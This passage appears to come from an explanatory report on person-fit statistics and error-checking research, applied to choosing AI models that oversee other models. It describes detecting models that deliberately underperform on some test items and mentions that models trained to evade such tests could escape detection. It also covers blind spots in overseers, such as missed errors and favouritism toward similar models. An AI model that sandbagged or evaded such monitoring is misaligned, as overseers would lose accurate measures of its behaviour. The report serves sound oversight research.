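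In *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research*, Sijtsma and Meijer (2001) estimate a test-taker's person response function by sorting the items by difficulty, dividing them into equal groups and calculating the share passed in each group. For example, they divide 80 items into eight groups of ten. Unusually low success on the easy groups suggests carelessness, while unusually high success on the hard ones suggests guessing.

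With our six items in groups of two, the three models have these results:

| Answers | Easy pair | Middle pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 011001 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 000111 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The function falls for 111000, stays flat for 011001 and rises for 000111. Two items per group are far too few for a real test, because one lucky answer could raise a group's result from 50% to 100%. Sijtsma and Meijer therefore test whether a rise between groups is larger than chance would explain. Their test is conservative and detects only fairly large rises, and they recommend the method as a diagnostic tool alongside statistics for the whole pattern.

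For an overseer, the left end of this function would be the most useful part, because a flat or low start would be a warning even if the model's total score were high.

The method requires the items to have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. This holds under the Rasch model but generally not under the two-parameter model. Suppose one item has a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 0.5, and a second has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 0 has a 62% chance of success on the first item and 50% on the second, so it finds the first easier. A model with an ability of 2 finds the first harder, with an 82% chance of success on it and 98% on the second.

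If the stronger model fails the item of difficulty −1 and passes the other, we would count a Guttman error even though that result isn't unusual. This matters most for leading models, whose abilities are far above the difficulty of many items. When discriminations vary, lz is safer than a count of Guttman errors because it uses the model's predicted chance of passing each item, given its ability. Researchers can also sort the items by those chances before counting Guttman errors.

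### Why the usual cutoffs for lz are wrong

If lz followed a standard normal distribution, 5% of ordinary test-takers would have an lz below −1.64 and 1% would have one below −2.33. Drasgow and colleagues offered the normal distribution only as an approximation, and their own data departed from it slightly. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024) explain in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* that it would be exact only if we knew the test-taker's true ability and the test had infinitely many items.

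The person-fit statistic lz varies less than it should when we compute it from an estimated ability. We choose the estimate to fit the answers, which hides some of the misfit. If a strong model fails several easy items, for instance, its estimated ability falls, and those failures look less surprising. We would therefore flag too few models with the usual cutoffs.

The statistician Tom Snijders published a correction for this in 2001. In Sinharay's simpler form, it subtracts a term from the variance:

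Corrected variance = Var(l) − [Σ P′ ln(P / (1 − P))]² / I

P′ is the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability, which equals P(1 − P) in the Rasch model, and I is the test's total information. The subtracted term can't be negative, so the correction never increases the variance. Testers call the corrected statistic lz∗.

The correction makes no difference to our three models, because the easy and hard items balance around an ability of 0 and the sum in brackets is zero. It does matter for a model that passes five of the six items, which has an estimated ability of about 2.44. For that model, the correction lowers the variance from 1.47 to 0.83. If the model failed the third easiest item, lz changes from −1.8 to −2.4.

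Having few items also skews the distribution of lz, giving it a long tail of low values. Our example is small enough to check this exactly. There are 20 ways to pass three of the six items, and the Rasch model gives the probability of each one even if we don't know the true ability. Among ordinary models with this score, 53% would answer 111000, and 1.6% would have five or more Guttman errors, as 011001 does. A normal distribution would put only 0.2% of models at or below the lz of 011001. Such a pattern is still unusual, but about eight times as common as the normal distribution implies.

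Correcting the variance of lz doesn't remove its long tail. Among ordinary models that pass five of our items, 4.7% would fail the third easiest item or an easier one. The normal curve puts this probability at 3.5% for the original lz of −1.8 and 0.8% for the corrected value of −2.4, so here the correction gets the variance right but makes the estimated probability less accurate.

The problem shrinks on longer tests. Sinharay simulated a million ordinary test-takers for each of three test lengths and counted how many of them lz∗ would wrongly flag.

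| Items | Intended false flags: 1% | Intended false flags: 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 36 | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| 72 | 1.3% | 5.0% |

These figures use the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of ability. Two other common estimates, without an unnecessary mean adjustment found in textbooks and software, gave rates of 1.2% and slightly over 4% on the 12-item test.

Gorney and colleagues combine Snijders's correction with others that account for the lopsided distribution. In their simulations, the combined corrections kept false flags under control and still detected a reasonable share of unusual patterns.

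Simulated cutoffs don't rely on the normal curve. A program generates thousands of answer patterns from the fitted item response model, estimates an ability from each pattern as if it were real, and calculates its lz. The cutoff for a 5% false-flag rate is the value that 5% of the simulated lz values fall below. This takes more computing but accounts for the estimated ability and the length of the test.

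Researchers can also base the cutoff on real test-takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* puts the cutoff where 10% of the models in its cohort fall below it, which works only if most of those models answered normally.

### Missed patterns and false flags

An unusual pattern is hard to detect on a short test. Suppose a model always fails the easiest of our six items but otherwise behaves as the Rasch model predicts for an ability of 0. If we flag only the most unusual 5% of patterns for each score, we will flag this model on about 30% of tests. We can't flag a model that passes all six items, because only one pattern gives full marks. For a strong overseer, a test with many easy items and a few hard ones may therefore need hundreds of items before a handful of failures is informative.

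Better statistics can improve detection only up to a limit. *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores* reports that the best possible method could detect a moderately high share of two kinds of altered score on a long test. At low false-flag rates, one standardised form of the log-likelihood detected about 65% as many cheating-type scores as that method.

If a supervisor already suspects a particular weakness, a test for that weakness may be more powerful than a general one. Sinharay recommends this approach and points to a statistic that compares a test-taker's ability on two sets of items. A supervisor worried about routine errors could use it to test whether an overseer's ability is lower on easy items than on hard ones. Choosing the two sets before seeing the results is important, because almost any model will look uneven if we sort the items by what it got wrong.

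Running many tests makes a false flag more likely, even when every cutoff is right. If a supervisor checks one overseer separately in ten domains, with a 5% false-flag rate in each and independent results, an ordinary overseer has about a 40% chance of at least one flag. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per domain brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but it also misses more genuine problems and relies on the far end of the distribution, where the normal curve is least accurate.

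Testing an AI model again on new items is often a better option. An ordinary model has only a 0.25% chance of being falsely flagged twice in a row at the 5% level, if the two results are independent. Repeating the same items is less convincing, because a wrong answer key would produce the same flag again.

The item response model can also be wrong. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* reports that, in simulations, using the wrong item response model greatly increased false flags at particular ability levels, even when the overall false-flag rate looked close to normal. Meijer and Tendeiro (2012), in *The use of the lz and lz∗ person-fit statistics*, recommend checking that the item response model fits before judging any individual test-taker. If a test mixes mathematics with reading diagrams, an AI model that is good at one and bad at the other may be flagged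 simply because a single ability level can't describe it. Testing each domain separately would be more informative.

### What a flag leaves open

A flag means that the score summarises the pattern of answers poorly, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the SAT data, Drasgow and colleagues examined 464 students whose answers they had not altered. On the version of the statistic that uses which option each student chose, 20 of them scored below −2.4, where a normal distribution would predict about four. Eleven of the 20 had left at least 30 of the 85 questions blank, which was unusual but gave no reason to suspect cheating.

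Testers who investigate fraud are supposed to look for other evidence, such as seating charts, video recordings and interviews, because a false accusation can do serious harm. For a model, the equivalent would be to read the failed items, check their answer keys and run them several times to see whether the model fails them consistently or only occasionally. If the model unexpectedly passed hard items, the supervisor should check whether those items were in its training data.

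The absence of a flag is also limited evidence, because the calibration cohort defines what counts as unusual. If nearly every model fails a question that people find easy, IRT will estimate that it is hard, and failing it will not lower a model's person-fit. A weakness that all the available overseers share would therefore go unnoticed. To find one, a supervisor would need to check the overseer's success rate directly on items that people have rated as easy.

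## What has person-fit analysis found in language models?

The few studies that have applied person-fit statistics to language models show that the statistics can detect when a model changes its behaviour on only some items, and that weak models produce more unusual response patterns than strong ones. However, the two studies with the most models compare each model with the others, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. None of the studies tested models as overseers, so any conclusion about oversight is an inference.

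### What the safety benchmarks measured

The largest study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and kept 5,067 items for analysis. A model passed an item by giving the response the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one or telling the truth. "Ability" here therefore means a tendency to give the rewarded response, not skill at difficult tasks.

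The researchers estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and found that three underlying factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance between models. A single factor explained only 47%. The statistical criteria clearly ruled out a single factor, though they differed on whether there were two or three. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that did well on some benchmarks tended to do badly on another, and averaging all eight would partly cancel out these differences. The researchers calculated lz within a single benchmark, so an uneven profile across benchmarks could not cause a flag.

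The item estimates were unstable because there were far more items than models. An item that separates the available models perfectly gets an extremely high discrimination estimate, even if the separation is luck. The researchers used priors to keep the estimates moderate, a technique called regularisation. To test it, they split the models into two groups, used the first group to find the 25 most discriminating items, and checked how well those items separated the models in the second. Without priors, the items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

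Inflated discrimination estimates could also produce false person-fit flags. Suppose a model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty. If the item's discrimination is 1, the model has a 27% chance of failing, so a failure is unremarkable. If luck raises the estimated discrimination to 4, the predicted chance of failure drops to 2%, and the same failure looks like jaggedness.

### Detecting underperformance

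The researchers then tested whether lz could detect underperformance, meaning test results that don't reflect a model's usual behaviour. They used 196 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. In some runs, a model behaved differently on every item. In others, it did so only on items in one category or with a particular feature. The researchers flagged runs with an lz of −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that gave a 10% false-positive rate among 171 unaltered models.

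| Where the model's behaviour changed | Runs flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One category of items | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Items with a particular feature | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Every item | 11 of 31 | 35% |

These rates are approximate because there were so few runs, but the difference between selective and uniform changes is too large to be chance. A model that changes by a similar amount on every item looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Uniform changes shifted the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective changes.

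A second test uses this difference by comparing a model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate. It flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together flagged 94% to 97% of each kind of run. But the second test requires a trustworthy earlier result, which may not exist for a new overseer. Using both tests also gives an ordinary model two chances to be flagged, so the 10% false-positive rate applies only to lz.

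A standard normal distribution would put the 10% cutoff at −1.28 instead of −0.87. That lower cutoff would have flagged fewer of the unaltered models and might have missed more of the altered ones.

These detection rates may not apply to an overseer that fails easy items. The altered models responded more cautiously than usual, which raised their scores on this benchmark. The statistic lz responds to both unexpected passes and unexpected failures, but may not detect them equally well. The researchers also did not train any model to evade the tests, and they warn that models trained to do so might be harder to catch.

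### When equal abilities hide different answers

Models with similar abilities can still fail different items. In 41 of 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-item test could not tell the two models apart on any of the eight benchmarks. These pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of that disagreement is chance, because a model's results vary between runs. The median variation was about 3% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another with a less stable grading method.

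Comparing individual answers can also reveal that a model has changed. After two months, one model on an online service had different results on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark, whereas the researchers expected about 2% from chance. A supervisor who uses an overseer through such a service should therefore repeat the tests from time to time, even if the model's name stays the same.

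### Lucky answers from weak models

Person-fit analysis has also found that models' medical knowledge is often uneven across topics. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 language models 1,100 multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of 11 topics, and fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each topic. Kimi K2, for example, ranked about tenth overall, but its estimated ability in communication skills was almost one unit higher than that of GPT-5, the overall leader. That topic had the fewest usable questions, so its estimates are the least certain.

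Luo and colleagues measured person-fit with Zh, a version of lz, and flagged values below −1.96 as unusual. Weak models were flagged much more often than strong ones, which mostly fitted the expected pattern, although some models were flagged at every level of ability. A weak model usually fell below the cutoff if it correctly answered three or more very hard questions in a topic, meaning questions that fewer than 20% of the models answered correctly.

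Luo and colleagues suggest that the weak models were responding to superficial features of the questions. Guessing is a simpler possible explanation. The two-parameter model doesn't account for it, so lucky correct answers on very hard questions look more surprising than they are.

The results for strong models are encouraging for oversight, but the choice of questions may have hidden some jaggedness. Before estimating abilities, Luo and colleagues removed 455 of the 1,100 questions because success on them correlated too weakly with success on the rest of the topic. This filter also removed any question on which better models tended to do worse. It sensibly excludes faulty questions, but it could also exclude questions that expose a real weakness in strong models.

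Success rates by difficulty look less encouraging at first, because eleven of the top 20 models did no better on the "extremely easy" questions than on the "easy" ones. Most of the gaps were below four percentage points, but OpenAI's Codex Mini, one of the three best models, passed 88.5% of the extremely easy questions and 98.1% of the easy ones.

When so many models show the same dip, the questions may be the cause. If questions differ in discrimination, a strong model can be less likely to get a question right than another question with a higher estimated difficulty. A dip like Codex Mini's is therefore a reason to inspect the failed questions, but it doesn't prove that the model is jagged.

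### Unusual compared with whom?

Person-fit depends on which items we expect a test-taker to find easy, and these can differ between people and models. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski et al., 2026) compared 931 high-school students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test. The chatbots were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an older model from each company.

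We can construct an example from six of these questions. The pass rates in this table are real, but the model in the last column is imaginary.

| Question | Students who passed | Chatbot attempts that passed | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Fail |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Fail |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | Fail |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Pass |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Pass |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Pass |

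The table lists the questions from easiest to hardest for students. In that order, the model's answers are 000111, which gives nine Guttman errors, the most possible, so the model is as unusual as it could be compared with students. For chatbots, the order from easiest to hardest is 17, 16, 19, 7, 6 and 22. In this order, the same answers become 111000, which gives no Guttman errors, so the model is ordinary compared with chatbots.

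We chose these questions because the two groups differ so much on them. But even across all 22 questions, the two groups' published pass rates have a rank correlation of only about 0.04, so the chatbots' results are almost no help in predicting which questions students found hard. The gap may be smaller for the newest models, since the older chatbots in the group had much lower scores.

A weakness shared by every model would be even harder to detect. If 95% of people pass an item but only 3% of models do, a typical test-taker's failure lowers the log-likelihood by 3.0 when we estimate difficulty from people's answers, but by only 0.03 when we estimate it from models' answers. If every model fails, the analysis may exclude the item. The safety study removed items on which all the models had the same result, because such items can't distinguish between models.

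### Chatbots in a group of students

Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) found the same effect in a real experiment, reported in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*. They collected 20 sets of answers from each of three chatbots, including GPT-4o, and mixed each chatbot's answers with those of real test-takers on the chemistry test and on a university entrance test in quantitative reasoning. They then calculated four person-fit statistics, including a count of Guttman errors.

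When a chatbot supplied 5% of the answer sets, its answers fitted worse than people's on every statistic and both tests. As its share rose to 25%, the gap shrank and most of the differences were no longer statistically significant. The same chatbot answers now had more influence on which questions counted as easy.

A smaller sample may explain part of the loss of significance. Strugatski and Alexandron raised the chatbot's share by reducing the number of people from 380 to 60, which made any difference harder to detect. Repeated attempts by one chatbot are also not independent, so the results for the smallest share are probably less certain than their very low p-values suggest. Still, the average gap shrank too, as we would expect if the reference group mattered.

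A supervisor can also look for shared weaknesses one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning if members of two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of passing it. Zeinfeld and colleagues tested for this and flagged six chemistry questions on which chatbots did worse than comparable students and four on which they did better. Chemistry experts found that several of the six required reading diagrams or noticing subtle wording.

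To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times. The method flagged none of the 40 questions on the quantitative test but repeatedly flagged three chemistry questions. All three were poor at separating strong students from weak ones, so the researchers recommend leaving such questions out.

### Do models and people find the same items hard?

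The chemistry test is an extreme case, but other exams also show weak agreement between models and students. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used the Rasch model to estimate question difficulty from the answers of more than 20 models to medical, English and American university entrance exams, and compared the results with difficulty estimates from real students. When the models rated how hard students would find each question, their ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the student estimates. The estimates from the models' own answers matched even less well. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models, which may partly explain the weak agreement, because when models find a test easy, their answers give little information about which questions are harder for them.

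Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, used questions from a national American school assessment, with difficulties already estimated from students' answers. For each of 18 open models, they compared the probability the model assigned to the correct answer with an average student's predicted chance of success. The correlations were generally low. They were negative on some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, meaning that models tended to be more confident in the correct answer on questions that students found harder. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and stronger models might behave differently.

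*RankLLM* (2026) found that difficulty estimates from a group of models of many sizes matched the majority view of 20 human judges 90% of the time, while groups of similar-sized models matched it only 39% to 64% of the time. A varied calibration cohort therefore seems better than one of only leading models. But human judgements of difficulty may differ from people's actual results, and a varied cohort can't reveal a weakness that all its members share.

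The safest approach is to measure how well item difficulties estimated from models agree with those estimated from people on the test in question. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) proposes using the correlation between the two sets of estimates. In simulations, the correlation fell as more items worked differently for models and people. A supervisor could use it to decide whether difficulty estimates from models are an acceptable substitute for human ones.

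Brazil's national secondary-school exam has official difficulty estimates based on many test-takers, and *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory* applies them to language models. It reports that similar overall accuracy can hide gaps of more than one standard deviation between domains. Human difficulty estimates can therefore reveal differences between domains as well as unusual patterns within them.

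A scale based on people's answers can also show that a model's answers are too predictable. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had a model answer a survey about computer and phone skills as 1,300 imaginary people. On a scale based on 6,245 real adults, the responses to 12 of the 14 questions were more predictable than the Rasch model implies. The survey covered self-reported skills rather than performance, but the result shows that a cutoff for unlikely patterns would miss some ways models differ from people.

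### What each calibration can detect

The two kinds of calibration reveal different forms of jaggedness. The table follows from how the statistics work and assumes that the test has enough suitable items.

| Pattern of failure | Difficulty estimated from models | Difficulty estimated from people |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails items that people and other models find easy | Visible | Visible |
| Nearly all models fail items that people find easy | Hidden | Visible |
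| One model fails items that other models find easy but people find hard | Visible | Hidden |
| A model does worse by the same margin on every item | Hidden | Hidden |

Calibrating difficulty on models helps a supervisor compare candidate overseers, because it shows which ones have weaknesses the others lack. Finding weaknesses that all the candidates share requires difficulty estimates from people, but these may flag nearly every candidate and so give little help in choosing between them.

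A model may also be flagged on a human scale because it passes many items that people find hard, which is no reason to reject it as an overseer. The supervisor can use the person response function to tell these successes from failures on easy items. If the overseer will review specialised work, the people who supply the difficulty estimates would also need to know the field. School exams are a convenient source of human data, but they can't show which errors in a long proof or a large program an expert would easily spot.

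## Does a model that can solve a problem also catch errors in it?

Models that are better at solving problems are generally better at checking other models' answers, but a solving score is a poor guide to how many errors a model will catch in a particular job. In one experiment, the same model caught 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a strong model's. Most of the research on this question used models from 2024 and 2025. Today's leading models would probably score higher on the same tests, but as overseers they would also have to check stronger models' work.

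### When checking is easier than solving

Solving a hard Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a filled grid only requires confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once and that the original clues are unchanged. One repeated digit in any of them is enough to reject the grid. Checking a recalled fact is no easier than recalling it. To judge whether a battle took place in 1648, a model needs to know the date or look it up, just as it would if asked when the battle took place.

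In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) wrongly says that no such shortcut exists. To test whether A times B equals C, a checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, this takes about 30,000 multiplications, compared with a million to compute the product by the schoolbook method. A wrong answer passes one test at most half the time, so it would pass ten in a row less than once in 1,000. An overseer benefits only if it knows the shortcut and uses it.

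Models often seem to check answers without looking for shortcuts. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning of models checking answers and found that they tended to solve the problem again and compare results. In 39.1% of the cases where a model wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake. A model that checks this way will raise false alarms on problems it can't solve.

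Lu and colleagues compared tasks by how much a checker would help a solver that kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. They call this the verifier gain:

Gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points over the solver alone. This gain is more informative than the checker's accuracy. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

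Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks. The gains from checking were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school and contest mathematics than for questions that depend on scientific or general knowledge. This fits the idea that checking helps most where it is easier than solving.

### Strong solvers make subtler mistakes

Zhou and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the solver and the strength of the checker. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and checkers, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and a problem counted as easy if the models usually solved it. Each checker then judged up to eight of each solver's attempts at a problem without seeing a reference answer. Where possible, half of those attempts were correct.

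Checkers raised fewer false alarms on easier problems, but their catch rates showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Catch rates depended much more on the strength of the solver. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the math errors made by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every solver had made at least one error, so the gap doesn't simply reflect strong solvers failing on different problems.

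Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy for the checker to find. Strong solvers were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so their solutions looked sound.

This can cancel much of the benefit of a better solver. Suppose a weak solver makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers and a strong one makes 100. If a checker catches 68% of the weak solver's errors and 17% of the strong one's, 96 errors remain from the weak solver and 83 from the strong one. OpenAI's automatic reviewer may have helped less with Astra for a similar reason, though misbehaviour by an agent is different from a wrong answer in mathematics.

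### How closely checking follows solving

Across all the problems, the models that solved more were also better at checking answers. Zhou and colleagues measured checking by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers accepted, so guessing scores 50%. The relationship was strongest for problems of medium difficulty, with correlations above 0.9. On hard problems, better solvers were barely better at checking, and balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%.

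The result for easy problems is the most relevant to jaggedness. Among models that could solve about 90% or more of them, slightly better solvers were much better checkers. A model that fails a few easy problems might therefore be a much weaker overseer than one that fails fewer. This is an inference from a comparison between models, and "easy" means easy for models, not for people.

Proofs are a harder test because a checker can't simply compare final answers. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

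Of the 29 checkers in the study, GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy on individual steps, 86.5%. The weaker ones mostly failed by accepting almost everything. The published scores imply these rates for four of the checkers:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 78.5% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 43.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
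| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The three solvers also checked their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that an overseer may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

However, a checker that accepted every step would match the solver's score without catching any errors, because it would be right about every step the solver got right. A checker scores higher than the solver if it catches more errors than it raises false alarms. On the full set, 58% of the steps were correct, and GPT-4.1 judged about 63% of all steps correctly while missing 86% of the errors. A higher score than the solver's is therefore weak evidence that a checker is useful for oversight.

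Giving a checker more time to reason helped more than asking it repeatedly. When gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reasoned at length, its score rose from 60 to 71 on a measure that combines how often it catches errors with how often it accepts correct steps. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts made almost no difference, probably because the quick checker repeated many of the same mistakes across attempts.

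### Checking one's own mistakes

A model's own errors may be the hardest for it to catch, because whatever led to a mistake could also make it look right. Lu and colleagues tested this by having models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from unrelated families. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from unrelated families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models.

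Training in reasoning made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking other families' work, but it reduced how much they gained from checking their own answers. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem, so any errors left in their answers have often survived one check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

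Models also seem worse at catching errors from models similar to them. Even across model families, checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This is more direct evidence than shared failures on a test, because one model was checking another's mistakes.

Judging how well a model checks its own proofs requires comparing it with other models on the same proofs. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two solvers. But GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may just have been harder to spot.

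### Contradictions and missing steps

A checker's ability can also depend on the type of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took sound explanations of moral judgements about 400 pictured situations and created faulty versions by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Six models (including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 800 people judged whether the explanations contained an error. A repeat test used 50 explanations of each type, with five attempts at each.

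| Type of error | Caught by the six models | Caught in the repeat test | Caught by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 70–94% | 100% | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 50–88% | 95.6% | 66.3% |
| Missing step | 30–68% | 28.4% | 39.4% |

A checker can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but has to know what should have been there to notice a missing step. People also found missing steps the hardest, so this order of difficulty isn't unique to models. In the repeat test, the gap was more than 70 percentage points for models and about 30 for people.

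In the repeat test, the checker mostly missed the same steps each time. If every missing step had the same independent 28.4% chance of being noticed on each try, the checker would have caught 81% of them at least once in five tries. It caught only 42% and missed the other 58% all five times.

Better instructions helped the checker catch more of the missing steps. It caught 31% of them when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the instructions defined the three types of error, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. Telling the checker to look specifically for missing premises raised the catch rate to 90%, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 50% and lowered the catch rate for contradictions from 98% to 82%. A low catch rate may therefore partly reflect the instructions, but a supervisor can name only the types of error they already expect.

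Some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating, and moral explanations differ from technical work. Still, Pandit and colleagues describe a similar failure in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and an open model checking the proof accepted the step.

The mix of errors in a test can therefore change an overseer's score considerably. At the detection rates in the repeat test, a checker would catch 75% of errors if the three types were equally common, but only 42% if four fifths of the errors were missing steps. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common fault in explanations the six models wrote themselves, although the team relied on GPT-5.2 to identify the faults.

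### Does the overseer have to be stronger?

A stronger checker is not always much better than a weaker one. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank in three cases where neither checker added much: very easy problems, very hard problems and the work of strong solvers.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, asked whether a model of similar ability could expose errors just by finding an answer surprising. One model writes an answer, and a second model reads it and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). The measure of surprise is:

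Surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p)

T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the second model gave each one. If it gave every token a 50% chance, the surprise is 2. If it gave every token a 1% chance, the surprise is 100, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

The researchers then tested whether error detection improved when the second model was much more accurate than the first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the size of the gap hardly mattered (a rank correlation of 0.12). On TriviaQA, where models must supply the facts themselves, larger gaps went with better error detection (0.63). There was no significant trend on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

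Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident mistakes on multiple-choice questions, so a model of the same size from another family can expose them. For example, Qwen-7B's surprise was higher for a wrong answer from OLMo-7B than for a correct one about 90% of the time. But on trivia questions, a model of the same size may lack the same facts.

This explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two tests is uncertain. The published p-values imply only about 12 pairs of models per test, so the true correlation on MMLU could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.65, which includes the TriviaQA result. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and no checker was less accurate than its solver, so the study didn't test whether a weaker overseer would work.

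A model's surprise at an answer is also different from its verdict on whether the answer is right. When the researchers asked the second model directly for a verdict, it did barely better than chance in three of the four test settings. An overseer that reports only "correct" or "incorrect" may therefore omit useful information in its probabilities.

### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

If different families expose each other's errors because they make different mistakes, that advantage will shrink as their mistakes converge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found signs of this. They needed a measure that accounts for accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA, is:

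κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average chance that both models choose the same option. Expected agreement is the figure for two independent models with the same accuracies, p₁ and p₂, on questions with k options:

Expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time if they were independent. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 81.3% of the time, so if the actual figure is 85%, κ is 0.20. The second pair agrees more often but is less similar by this measure.

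Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the test.

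Goel and colleagues also compared more than 100 open models and found that models from different developers had grown more similar as they became more capable. If this continues, choosing an overseer from another company will give less protection than it once did.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the trend with a different measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In three datasets with 349, 71 and 20 models, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture or a similar size, also agreed more often on wrong answers.

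Newer models still share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed 15 of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those, about twice the rate expected by chance. The excess was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model tested, but that comparison covered only 12 questions.

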